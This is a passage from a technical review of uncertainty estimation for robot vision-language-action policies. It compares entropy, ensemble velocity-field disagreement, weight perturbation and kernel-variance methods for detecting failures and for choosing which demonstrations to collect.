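Girgin, Pignat and colleagues (2020), in *Active Improvement of Control Policies with Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model*, used "aleatoric" for variation between demonstrations and "epistemic" for a lack of demonstrations. Their robot arm learned to put a cup into a box without hitting obstacles. They split the covariance of its policy into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. Away from the data, the aleatoric part stays constant within each component of the model, while the epistemic part grows with distance. They note that roboticists typically use the variation between demonstrations to adjust an arm's compliance, or how readily it gives way when something pushes it. Where the demonstrators' paths differ widely, the exact path probably matters less.

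Much of this variation is a choice between a few distinct options, called modes. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of picking up object A, B or C first, grasping from the side or from above, and passing an obstacle on the left or right.

Demonstrators also move at different speeds. Suppose two people carry the mug 30 cm along the same path, one in two seconds and the other in three. After one second, the first has covered 15 cm and the second 10 cm, so their positions differ by 5 cm even though their routes are identical. *SURE* (2026) addresses this in a policy built on OpenVLA. During training, it uses soft dynamic time warping to compare predicted and demonstrated chunks. This method stretches or shrinks one sequence in time to match the other. A separate probabilistic output represents the variation in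 position and rotation.

### Instructions that fit more than one goal

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives "clean this up" as an example of a command that doesn't specify what, where, how or when. "Put the mug by the sink" leaves only the choice of mug unclear.

It's debatable whether this uncertainty is aleatoric. Suppose half of the people who say this sentence in front of a blue and a white mug mean the blue one. A million more recordings would leave the split at 50/50, so the uncertainty is aleatoric under the definition used here. But the owner knows which mug they mean, and asking them would add the answer to the robot's input, just as a second camera would add the view behind the bottle. The uncertainty is therefore aleatoric for a policy that has to act on one instruction, but removable for a robot that can ask. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who base the label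 on what the modeller could reduce, might call it epistemic once the robot can ask.

Part of the uncertainty about an ambiguous instruction may be epistemic even if the robot doesn't ask a question. If the robot's owner always uses the blue mug, the policy would learn this from recordings of her household but not from recordings of other households.

Developers can avoid some aleatoric uncertainty. If an instruction is ambiguous, someone in the kitchen can tell the robot which mug to bring, even though nobody can predict whether the mug will slip.

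### Token entropy, sampling spread and ACE

For a policy with discrete action tokens, the entropy can be calculated directly from the output probabilities. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes it for OpenVLA at every time step, separately for each of the seven numbers in the action, then averages the seven values. This average can be low even when the policy is split between two distinct actions. If the mugs stand to the left and right, the number for sideways movement may have an entropy of 1 bit while the other six are nearly certain, so the average is only about 0.14 bit.

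Flow-matching and diffusion heads don't provide such probabilities, but a monitor can draw several chunks for the same observation and measure their spread. Variance is a poor measure of uncertainty here. If half of the sampled chunks pass 10 cm to the left of the bottle and half pass 10 cm to the right, the standard deviation is 10 cm. It is also about 10 cm if the samples evenly cover a 35 cm strip that includes the bottle. In the second case, the samples are much less concentrated, and many of them would hit the bottle.

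Entropy over positions separates the two. With bins 5 cm wide, the samples on two clean routes fill two bins, for an entropy of 1 bit, while the even spread fills seven, for about 2.8 bits. Römer and colleagues build their action-chunk entropy (ACE) on this idea. They draw $B$ chunks of $H$ steps, sort the predicted hand positions at each step into bins along each axis, and add up the entropies:

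$$s_{\text{ACE}} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \hat{E}\big(a^{(1)}_{t+i}, \dots, a^{(B)}_{t+i}\big).$$

Here $a^{(j)}_{t+i}$ is step $i$ of the $j$-th chunk sampled at time $t$, and $\hat{E}$ is the entropy estimate from the bins. Römer and colleagues treat the steps separately because estimating the entropy of whole chunks would take far too many samples. As a result, ACE cannot distinguish chunks that each stay on one side of the bottle from chunks that swap sides halfway, as long as half of the samples are on each side at every step.

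ACE is one half of FIPER, a runtime monitor. On its own, it reached an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) of 0.74 over five tasks. It scored lowest on sorting blocks, at 0.65, and highest on folding a rope into a pretzel, at 0.82. Each task had its own diffusion or flow-matching policy that took no instructions, so none was a VLA policy. Römer and colleagues also provoked failures by changing details such as the size of the blocks, so ACE may have responded partly to unfamiliar scenes.

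Measures of spread from a single policy can also reflect a lack of demonstrations, so they are not clean measures of aleatoric uncertainty, even though Keller and colleagues describe them as largely aleatoric. At the start of their LIBERO-10 study, SmolVLA had seen demonstrations for only three of the ten tasks, and its sampled actions spread more widely on the other seven. The rank correlation between ACE and the lack of demonstrations was 0.64 at that point and 0.21 after ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations. Within a task, ACE and the token entropy of the vision-language backbone both ranked failures near or below chance.

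### Why a wide spread may be harmless

The same entropy can accompany very different risks:

| Situation | Entropy of the action | Chance of failure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left or right of the bottle, both sides free | 1 bit | 0% |
| Blue or white mug, only one of them wanted | 1 bit | 50% |
| A practised grip that slips one time in five | 0 bits | 20% |

An alarm set to go off at 1 bit would stop the robot unnecessarily at the bottle and miss every slip. Römer and colleagues report temporarily high uncertainty in successful rollouts, for example because the demonstrations were diverse or imperfect. Tang and colleagues identify small, harmless hand adjustments as another cause.

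A narrow spread can mislead too. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. They started the block 180° away from its target, so pushing it clockwise or counterclockwise worked equally well. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image in each training batch, which kept the data exactly balanced. Ten separately trained diffusion policies still pushed the block in one preferred direction in 97.6% of rollouts on average. Eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 rollouts.

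Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse to how diffusion policies learn. Training adds random noise to a demonstrated chunk and teaches the network to recover the original by minimising squared error. Under heavy noise, clockwise and counterclockwise chunks look alike, so the best answer is close to their average. As the noise decreases, the network should separate the two directions. A reference calculation made directly from the demonstrations did this and produced both directions about equally often. The trained networks, however, responded only weakly to differences between noisy chunks, so a small bias towards one side could determine the direction. When Zhang and colleagues matched each chunk in training with a nearby noise sample instead of a random one, the share of the less-used direction rose 6- to 14.6-fold on three two-way tasks.

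A 97.6% to 2.4% split has an entropy of about 0.16 bit, compared with 1 bit in the demonstrations. The preferred direction also varied between training runs, so an ensemble of such policies would disagree strongly. The entropy formula would count this disagreement as epistemic, even though the variation in the data was aleatoric and more demonstrations of the same kind would not obviously help.

### How the spread becomes a failure

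Suppose half of the demonstrators pass the bottle at −10 cm and half at +10 cm, and a regression head minimises the squared error. For a prediction $a$, the expected error is

$$\tfrac12(a+10)^2 + \tfrac12(a-10)^2 = a^2 + 100 ,$$

which is smallest at $a = 0$, where the bottle stands. The arm drives straight into it, with no spread in the output to warn of the problem. If 60% of the demonstrators go left, the best prediction moves only to −2 cm, which still hits the bottle.

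OpenVLA-OFT instead uses the absolute error, for which the best prediction is the median. With a 60/40 split, the median is −10 cm, and the arm passes safely on the left. With an exact 50/50 split, every value between −10 and +10 cm has the same expected error, so predictions that cause a collision have no higher training loss than the safe routes.

An action head that samples can represent both routes, but it draws new noise for every chunk. If the arm has barely moved when the next chunk begins, the scene looks almost the same, and the head may choose the other side. With independent 50/50 draws, three consecutive chunks would include a change of side 75% of the time. The arm would swing from one side to the other and might reach the bottle while still between the two routes. Longer chunks carry the arm further to one side before the next draw, but they make the robot slower to react. Blending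 overlapping chunks can make this worse, because a blend of a left route and a right route passes through the middle.

A wrong guess about the mug produces no such wobble, because once the arm moves towards the white mug, the images resemble demonstrations in which the white mug was the right one. The entropy can be high briefly at the start and low for the rest of the rollout.

### Short spikes in long rollouts

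Tang and colleagues call the resulting problem the "averaging trap". Suppose a failed rollout of 300 steps has an entropy of 3 bits for 20 consecutive steps and 0.5 bits otherwise, while a successful one stays at 0.7 bits throughout. The failure averages 0.67 bits and the success 0.70, so the success looks more uncertain. Taking the highest average over any 70-step window instead gives 1.21 bits for the failure and 0.70 for the success.

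They tested this on OpenVLA with 500 rollouts in each of four LIBERO suites. Half of the rollouts served to set parameters and thresholds and the other half to measure performance. One variant gave more weight to time steps at which a number in the action changed sign, for example when the hand reversed direction. The last variant tuned the window length, the weight on reversals and the weights of the seven numbers for each suite. The AUROC values were as follows:

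| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average over the whole rollout | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Highest 70-step window | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| Highest 60-step window, reversals weighted | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| Window and weights tuned for each suite | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

Most of the gain comes from the window. On LIBERO-10, which has long tasks, the plain average ranked failures slightly worse than chance. The highest single value did even worse, because successful rollouts also contain very short entropy spikes. Performance levelled off at windows of 50 to 90 steps, or 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, so the useful signal seems to be a few seconds of raised entropy rather than one uncertain step.

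Failed rollouts are longer, which may explain some of the gain but not all of it, because the highest single value also benefits from longer rollouts and did badly. The scores also use complete rollouts, so the AUROC doesn't show how often a warning would come in time.

The evidence on reversals is mixed. Tuning gave reversing steps a weight of 0.95 in Spatial and LIBERO-10 but only 0.05 in Object and Goal. Yet when Tang and colleagues applied the Spatial settings unchanged to the other suites, they reached 0.780 on Object and 0.819 on Goal, about the same as with settings tuned for those suites. On LIBERO-10, the Spatial settings reached 0.715, well below the 0.838 reached with tuning. The gripper received the highest possible weight in all four suites, which fits with failures that begin while the robot is grasping or releasing something.

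A score with a better AUROC didn't always classify rollouts more accurately. On Object, the fully tuned score classified 69.2% of the test rollouts correctly, compared with 74.4% for the plain average. OpenVLA succeeded in 68% of all Object rollouts, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as the tuned score.

### Asking the user or asking for a demonstration

Entropy doesn't show whether a robot should ask which mug to bring or ask for help with the movement. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) separates these cases by predicting what the sampled actions would achieve. Its system draws ten action sequences from a policy, and a world model (a network that predicts future camera images) predicts the result of each. A vision-language model describes the results in words. A second vision-language model then assigns probabilities to each distinct result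 matching the instruction and to the option "none of the above".

The second model tends to be overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues have it first list what the user might mean. With $L$ for the instruction, $\theta$ for a possible meaning and $\ell$ for the described results, the probability of option $y$ is

$$P(y \mid \ell, L) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \ell, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid L).$$

Suppose all ten samples fetch the blue mug, and the owner is equally likely to mean either mug. The blue mug then gets a probability of 0.5, and "none of the above" gets the other 0.5. Without the list of meanings, the model might have assigned nearly all the probability to the blue mug because it was the only mug in the samples.

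A conformal threshold, set on 80 labelled examples, determines which options are probable enough to keep. It aims to keep all correct options in at least 85% of cases, provided new requests resemble the labelled ones. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the three outcomes with a robot whose samples insert a block into the back left hole, insert it into the back right hole, or fail:

| Request | Back left | Back right | Failed insertion | None | Response |
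|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Back left hole | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Act |
| Hole on "my dominant-hand side" | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.15 | Ask the user |
| Front left hole | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.87 | Ask for a demonstration |

In the last case, a person steers the robot through the movement, and a small additional network learns the corrections. More demonstrations help here, as they do with epistemic uncertainty, but the policy isn't necessarily uncertain, since all ten samples may target the same wrong hole.

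The experiments covered a simulated task, placing a nut on a peg with its handle to the left or right, and two tasks on a real arm. Each task had 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. The table gives success rates in per cent, with clear instructions first:

| Method | Nut on peg | Cup into bin | Block into hole |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy alone | 45 / 25 | 35 / 35 | 30 / 30 |
| Model picks a sample, no calibration | 65 / 25 | 80 / 50 | 65 / 40 |
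| Calibrated, with questions | 60 / 55 | 85 / 65 | 70 / 55 |
| The same after learning from corrections | 70 / 65 | 90 / 80 | 75 / 70 |

Asking questions raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 to 30 percentage points over uncalibrated picking, but changed it by at most 5 points on clear ones. This is what we would expect if the questions mainly resolve ambiguity. But each condition had only 20 trials, so a 15-point gain is a difference of three trials.

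The system also needed less human help than EnsembleDAgger, which calls a person when an ensemble of policies disagrees. People intervened for an average of 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 16% for EnsembleDAgger, and 5% in the block task, compared with 26%. Yuan and colleagues count each question as one step because answering is easier than steering the arm, and this choice favours their method. They argue that disagreement about movements is a poor reason to call for help, since there may be several good ways to grasp a cup.

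These tests used diffusion policies, but Yuan and colleagues expect the method to work with any policy that can produce diverse samples, including VLA policies. They also assume that the world model's predictions and the descriptions are accurate. A collapsed policy like those in Push-T would cause a different error. If it fetches the white mug only 2.4% of the time, ten independent samples will all miss that mug about 78% of the time. Even if the instruction clearly asked for the white mug, the robot would then probably request a demonstration of something it had already seen many times in training.

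## Epistemic uncertainty: actions that the training data leave undetermined

If the sink stood at the right-hand end of the counter in every demonstration of the mug task, the demonstrations fit both a policy that learned "carry the mug to the sink" and one that learned "carry the mug 60 cm to the right". The two policies behave differently only in a kitchen where the sink is somewhere else. Lee and Har recorded a failure of this type in a LIBERO-PRO scene with a plate in a new position. π0.5 grasped the bowl correctly, then put it down where the plate had stood during training.

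Training data can also conflict. For example, half of the recordings might come from a household with a white worktop, where everyone passes the bottle on the left, and half from a household with dark wall tiles, where everyone passes it on the right. In a new kitchen with both features, either side fits the data, and the policy's choice depends on whether the network learned to rely on the worktop or the tiles. If people in kitchens like the new one also keep to one side, a few recordings from there would show which side, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

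Training produces a single set of weights, and details such as the order of the recordings can determine which rule those weights implement. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the policy still outputs an action chunk as smoothly as it would in a familiar one. Drawing more chunks with fresh noise does little to reveal the uncertainty, because they all come from the distribution that this one network learned. If the network learned to reach 60 cm to the right, every chunk may end there.

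A measure of epistemic uncertainty needs something to compare the policy with. One method from 2026 uses a second trained policy, another uses randomly altered copies of the same policy, and a third uses the training demonstrations.

### Velocity-field disagreement

In June 2026, Römer and colleagues introduced velocity-field disagreement (VFD), which compares flow-matching policies trained on the same data. The method starts from the epistemic term of the entropy formula, the mutual information between the action and the weights. This mutual information equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each ensemble member's distribution over actions and the ensemble's average distribution. The KL divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over actions drawn from $p$, and is zero if $p$ and $q$ are the same.

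The average of several flow-matching distributions is hard to compute with, so Römer and colleagues compare pairs of members instead:

$$I(y; w) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} D\Big(p_i \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j\Big) \le \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{M} D(p_i \,\|\, p_j).$$

The inequality follows from the convexity of the KL divergence in its second argument, and it can be loose. In the earlier example, where half of the members gave "left" 90% and the others gave it 10%, the mutual information is 0.53 bit but the pairwise bound is 1.27 bits. If half give "left" 100% and the others give it 0%, the mutual information is 1 bit and the bound is infinite. VFD is therefore better suited to ranking scenes than to measuring uncertainty in bits.

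Computing the pairwise divergences from action probabilities would be too expensive for a flow-matching policy. Römer and colleagues prove that velocities are enough. Let $s$ be the flow time (called $\tau$ in the training formula), which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished action. Then

$$D(p_1 \,\|\, p_2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_s \sim p_{1,s}} \big\lVert v_1(x_s) - v_2(x_s) \big\rVert^2 \, ds ,$$

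where $p_{1,s}$ is the distribution of partly denoised actions that the first policy produces at time $s$.

The proof calculates how fast the divergence grows along the flow. Both policies start from the same Gaussian noise, so the divergence is zero at $s = 0$. Its growth rate at time $s$ is the average product of two differences, one between the policies' velocities and one between the gradients of their log-densities. For the straight lines from noise to action that flow matching uses, the second difference is $s/(1-s)$ times the first, so the growth rate is the average squared velocity difference multiplied by $s/(1-s)$. As a check, for two bell curves with standard deviation 1 whose centres are a distance $d$ apart, integrating this rate gives $d^2/2$, their known KL divergence.

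The weight means that a disagreement counts for more when the action is nearly finished. With ten steps, at $s = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$, the weights rise from 0 to 9, and the last step has almost half of the total weight. The complete score for an observation $o$ is

$$u_{\text{VFD}}(o) = \frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0} \sum_{i \ne j}\, \sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1} \frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\, \big\lVert v_i(x^{(i)}_\ell, o) - v_j(x^{(i)}_\ell, o) \big\rVert^2 ,$$

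with $N$ steps and $x^{(i)}_\ell$ for the point that member $i$ reaches at step $\ell$ from the noise $x_0$. To compute it for two members, a program draws noise, follows the first member's velocity field and evaluates both members' velocities at every point on the way. It then does the same along the second member's path and averages the result over several noise samples, five in the June experiments.

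VFD evaluates both velocities at the same point, so harmless variety in the actions does not raise the score. If both members learned the same 50/50 split around the bottle, their velocity fields match and VFD is zero. Action-L2, which measures the distance between two independently drawn action chunks, would give about 20 cm half the time even for two identical policies.

Training several VLA policies from scratch would take too much compute, so Römer and colleagues built an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained policy several times on the same robot data, in a different random order each time. To test each uncertainty score, they ranked the ten LIBERO-10 tasks by average uncertainty and compared the ranking with SmolVLA's success rates. The rank correlation, with its sign reversed so that 1 is perfect, was 0.71 for VFD, 0.50 for Action-L2 and 0.62 for generative uncertainty (GU), which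 is the entropy of a Gaussian fitted to the action chunks that all members generate from the same noise. Ensembles of two, three and four members performed about equally well.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) also reports this comparison for two larger policies. The correlation for VFD dropped to 0.53 for X-VLA (900 million parameters) and to 0.44 for FastWAM (six billion parameters), which learned to predict future images as well as actions. VFD still ranked the tasks better than the other scores did.

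### SAVE: choosing which demonstrations to collect

Römer and colleagues also use VFD to choose new demonstrations, in a procedure called SAVE, which works in rounds. SAVE computes VFD for a pool of possible starting scenes and averages the scores within each task $k$ to get $U_k$. It then draws a task with probability proportional to $U_k^{\beta}$. For example, if there are two tasks with scores of 2 and 1 and $\beta$ is 2.5, SAVE has an 85% chance of drawing the first. Within the chosen task, it picks the most uncertain starting scene, and an expert demonstrates the task from there. After several such demonstrations, the ensemble trains on a mixture of old and new recordings so that it doesn't forget earlier tasks.

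In the June study, SAVE ran for 15 rounds of five demonstrations each on LIBERO-10. SmolVLA took an average of 10.0 rounds to reach 60% success with VFD and 12.7 with GU. Its final success rates were 67.1% with VFD and 64.0% with GU. With randomly selected demonstrations, it never reached 55% and finished at 54.6%. Römer and colleagues conclude that VFD needs at least 22% fewer demonstrations than the other uncertainty scores to reach similar performance.

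The reduction in rounds depends on the target success rate. VFD reached 50% success in 18% fewer rounds than GU, but it needed 5.0 rounds to reach 40%, slightly more than the 4.7 for a method that simply picked visually diverse scenes. These averages come from three training runs, and many have a standard deviation of a round or more.

Most of the benefit comes from using uncertainty to choose tasks. In Römer and colleagues' October experiments, this raised SmolVLA's late success rate by 11.1 percentage points over choosing tasks evenly, while using uncertainty to choose starting scenes added 3.4 points. They also tried SAVE on a real arm, with tasks of placing a bowl on a plate, stacking bowls, and putting a Lego brick in a drawer. After 150 demonstrations, the average score, with partial credit for completed steps, was 47% with VFD and 39% with the best alternative.

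### Detecting failures with VFD

VFD can also run during a rollout and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In the June study, it caught 79% of SmolVLA's failures on LIBERO-10, with an overall accuracy of 67%. But the policy succeeded in about 67% of its final test rollouts, so a monitor that always predicted success might have been about as accurate. At that success rate, catching 79% of failures with 67% accuracy would also mean that VFD flagged roughly 40% of the successful rollouts.

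The October tests are easier to interpret because they report balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for any monitor that always gives the same output. VFD reached 0.64 on Push-T, 0.79 on LIBERO-Plus (a version of LIBERO with changes such as new camera angles and object layouts) and 0.73 on the real arm, where the experimenters had added unfamiliar background objects such as fruit. It averaged 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best competitor, a detector of unfamiliar observations. That detector raised no alarm in 58% of the successful rollouts, compared with 81% for VFD. This suggests that two policies often agree on what to do in a scene that looks new but is still manageable.

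The second policy slows each prediction. On the real arm, a two-member ensemble added 89 milliseconds. Using four members raised the balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.78 but added 251 milliseconds. In the fastest version, the second policy was a copy of the first with random noise in its weights. It added 29 milliseconds and had a balanced accuracy of 0.68.

### Perturbing the weights of one policy

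Lee and Har's perturbation-based failure detection (PFD) relies on copies of the policy with slightly changed weights. These changes should barely affect an action that the training data firmly determine, but may lead to different movements if the data leave the action open.

For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, the $k$-th altered version is

$$W^{(k)} = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\, A^{(k)} \big(B^{(k)}\big)^{\!\top},$$

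where $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ have only $r$ columns of random Gaussian numbers, and $\sigma$ sets the strength. This low-rank form saves memory. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, a full random change needs 4.2 million numbers, but with $r = 64$, the value Lee and Har used, it needs about 262,000.

In π0.5, the method alters one matrix in every layer of the vision-language backbone except the first and leaves the action expert unchanged, so the score is meant to measure uncertainty about the scene and the instruction. The random numbers stay fixed for a whole rollout, so each variant behaves like one consistent alternative policy.

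There are five variants, the original and four altered copies, and only the original controls the robot. All five start from the same generation noise. Without this precaution, two variants could pass the bottle on different sides simply because they drew different noise. Let $a^{(k)}_{h,j}$ be the $j$-th number in the action that variant $k$ predicts for step $h$ of the chunk. The score is the variance of this number across the variants, averaged over all steps and all numbers in the action:

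$$u = \operatorname*{mean}_{h,\,j}\; \operatorname{Var}_k\, a^{(k)}_{h,j} .$$

Fixing the noise probably doesn't remove all of the harmless variation. If a noise sample lies close to the border between the left and right routes, a tiny change in the weights can switch it from one route to the other.

Lee and Har tested PFD on 6,000 LIBERO-PRO rollouts, 500 for each combination of four suites and three kinds of change. The closest comparison is action sampling, which keeps the weights fixed, draws five different noise samples and computes the same variance. The table also includes action-chunk entropy (ACE). All values are AUROCs averaged over the four suites.

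| What changed | PFD | Action sampling | ACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Object positions | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Environment | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Object appearance | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| All | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

PFD beat action sampling in all 12 combinations. The largest gain came when objects moved in the LIBERO-Object suite, where action sampling reached 0.484 and PFD 0.640. The policy failed in 79% of rollouts there, and PFD still gave a random success a higher score than a random failure more than a third of the time, possibly because all five variants often reached for the same remembered position.

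It's less clear that the failures in these tests were specifically epistemic. ACE measures the spread of a single policy's samples, yet it beat PFD in six of the 12 combinations, including all three with the long LIBERO-10 tasks. Each AUROC also pools ten tasks, so a score can do well by being higher on tasks that fail more often, even if it doesn't predict which attempts at a given task will fail.

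PFD needs no extra training, but someone has to choose $\sigma$. The best values in simulation were 0.6 for π0.5 and 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT. For a π0.5 policy fine-tuned on a real arm, the best value was 0.1, and at 0.3 the AUROC fell to 0.40. Lee and Har chose these values using rollouts with known outcomes, including ten failures on the real arm. A developer who wants to use PFD on a new robot may therefore need to record some failures first.

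The real arm was trained on 50 demonstrations of putting a green cup into a box, then tested with a black cup. On 30 successful and 20 failed rollouts, PFD reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.803 for action sampling and 0.716 for ACE. With so few rollouts, the standard error of each value is around 0.06, so the lead over action sampling could be due to chance. Random network distillation (RND), which measures how unfamiliar the policy's internal features are, did better than all three, at 0.948, but it averaged only 0.736 in simulation. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure may be more closely correlated when a robot has only one task.

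### Kernel variance: how well the demonstrations cover a scene

Keller and colleagues ask whether a second policy is necessary. Two policies tend to disagree where there are few relevant demonstrations, so one could measure that scarcity directly. Their method adds a small calculation, called a head, to a trained policy's internal features (embeddings) without changing the policy's actions.

The head stores the embeddings $Z = (z_1, \dots, z_N)$ of observations from the training demonstrations. It compares a new embedding $z$ with each of them using a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 with distance:

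$$k(z, z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The uncertainty is

$$u_{\text{KV}}(z) = k(z,z) - k(z,Z)\,\big(K_{ZZ} + \lambda I\big)^{-1} k(Z,z),$$

where $K_{ZZ}$ contains the kernel values between all pairs of stored embeddings, $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades and $\lambda$ is a small constant. This is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard model that treats the unknown function itself as random and becomes more certain near observed points.

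With a single stored observation and $\lambda = 0.001$, the formula reduces to $1 - k(z,z_1)^2/1.001$. The uncertainty is 0.001 at the stored observation, 0.63 at distance $\ell$ and 0.98 at distance $2\ell$. The inverse matrix prevents double counting, so a hundred recordings of the same scene lower the uncertainty at distance $\ell$ barely more than one recording does.

The formula doesn't include the demonstrated actions, so the head's output doesn't show whether the demonstrators agreed with each other or whether the policy learned correctly from them. Keller and colleagues treat the result as epistemic because it shrinks only with more data, but they note that this interpretation depends on whether the embeddings preserve the differences that matter for choosing an action.

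Two heads were built for SmolVLA. KV-CTX uses the output of the vision-language backbone. KV-DEC uses the action expert's internal state at the ninth of ten flow steps, so it has to run part of the action expert again. Scoring 500 starting scenes took 0.8 minutes of GPU time with KV-CTX, 8.9 with KV-DEC and 38.8 with VFD. In each round of SAVE, VFD also needed about 35 minutes to fine-tune the second policy.

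The heads matched the ensemble at ranking tasks. The rank correlation with success was 0.77 for KV-CTX, 0.75 for KV-DEC and 0.75 for VFD. Keller and colleagues also reran SAVE with the original code, which gives an independent check of the June results:

| Score used to choose | Final success, June study | Final success, rerun | New demonstrations out of 75 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 54.6% | 54.7% | 46 |
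| GU | 64.0% | 64.4% | 63 |
| VFD | 67.1% | 61.9% | 69 |
| KV-CTX | – | 65.7% | 75 |
| KV-DEC | – | 61.8% | 75 |

The rerun supports choosing demonstrations by uncertainty but not the ranking of VFD above GU. With three training runs per method, the differences among the four uncertainty scores could easily be due to chance. The code also allowed requests for demonstrations that the policy already had, and 29 of the 75 requests made by random selection were such repeats (last column). Some of the advantage of uncertainty scores over random selection may therefore come from avoiding repeats.

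### What the LIBERO-10 evaluation rewards

Keller and colleagues then tried a score that does not depend on the scene, $1/(1+n_k)$, where $n_k$ is the number of demonstrations of task $k$ in the training data. Its rank correlation with success was 0.82, higher than that of any of the learned scores.

The design of the test explains this. Before the extra demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 70–88% of its attempts at the three tasks it had already seen and almost never at the other seven. Any score that separates the two groups gets a high correlation. Separating them is still useful, because a robot in a new kitchen has no list of how many demonstrations cover each request. But the correlation shows only that the score can recognise an untrained task, such as loading a dishwasher, not that it can predict which attempts at the mug task will fail.

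After ten rounds of random demonstrations, Keller and colleagues compared attempts within the same task and found an AUROC for failure of 0.61 for KV-DEC, 0.57 for KV-CTX, 0.55 for VFD and 0.54 for GU. There was little for any score to detect because the standard starting scenes of a task are very similar and much of the variation in success occurs between repeated runs from the same scene. In a separate experiment, they used policies trained on all ten tasks and altered the starting scenes, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out the wrist camera. The AUROC within a task rose to 0.79 for KV-DEC, 0.76 for KV-CTX and 0.75 for VFD.

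### Heads for single inputs

Because the heads are cheap, one policy can have several. Keller and colleagues attached separate heads to the main camera, the wrist camera, the instruction and the robot's own state, before the network mixes these inputs. The table shows how well each score distinguished altered starting scenes from unaltered ones, as AUROC:

| Change | Main camera | Wrist camera | Instruction | Robot state | KV-CTX | KV-DEC | VFD |
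|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction in German | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Wrist image black | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Main camera moved and turned | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Reported hand position off by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Instruction for objects that are absent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

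A kitchen robot could use this to ask for specific help. If only the wrist-camera head gives a high value, the robot could ask its owner to wipe the lens, and if only the instruction head does, it could ask her to rephrase the request. Keller and colleagues proposed this kind of help but did not test it.

The single-input heads also caught an error that the whole-policy scores mostly missed. KV-CTX's AUROC stayed at chance when the reading of the hand's position was false, because that changes only a few of the 2,888 values it uses. The last row shows that single-input heads can miss a mismatch between inputs. If someone says "put the mug by the sink" and there is no mug in the room, the sentence and the room may each be familiar, so no single-input head responds. Heads attached after the network has mixed the inputs do detect the mismatch, reaching 0.81 for the instruction and 0.99 for the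 robot state.

An unfamiliar input does not always cause a failure. Among the changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others made every attempt fail.

### When ensemble members agree on a wrong action

If every member of an ensemble has learned "60 cm to the right", they all agree, and the robot confidently puts the mug in the wrong place in any kitchen with a different layout. Keller and colleagues cite several studies in which separately trained networks often converged to similar functions. The members of a VFD ensemble have even more in common, because they start from the same pretrained weights and are trained on the same recordings. Changing the order of the recordings can't remove a shortcut that all of them support.

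In response, Römer and colleagues point to their task rankings, in which even two-member ensembles stayed well calibrated in every round. They take this as a sign that the members had not collapsed into the same solution. The demonstration count weakens this argument, because members that differ only on untrained tasks would also produce a good ranking. The detection results are better evidence. In tests by Keller and colleagues, VFD distinguished altered starting scenes from normal ones with an average AUROC of 0.80, so the two policies usually disagreed more when the input was clearly unusual. But if the balanced accuracy of 0.72 and the 81% of successes without an alarm come from the same October rollouts, VFD missed about 37% of the failures. In some of those failures, the two policies may have agreed on the wrong action.

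PFD is probably more exposed to the objection, because its variants are all close to one trained policy. They can show that a learned rule is fragile, but they are unlikely to turn a firmly learned shortcut into the correct rule. As evidence against this worry, Lee and Har report that the PFD score crossed its alarm threshold before π0.5 put the bowl down at the plate's old location. The variants therefore produced different actions even though the original policy followed a memorised position. The AUROC of 0.640 for moved objects in LIBERO-Object suggests that the variants don't reliably differ in such cases.

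Kernel-variance heads don't depend on disagreement between members, so a head could still flag the open-laptop scene as unlike any demonstration, even though every member gives "left" 99%. A head fails when a new scene's embedding lies close to those of the demonstrations but the right action has changed. Keller and colleagues warn that averaging over image tokens, as their heads do, can hide relevant differences.

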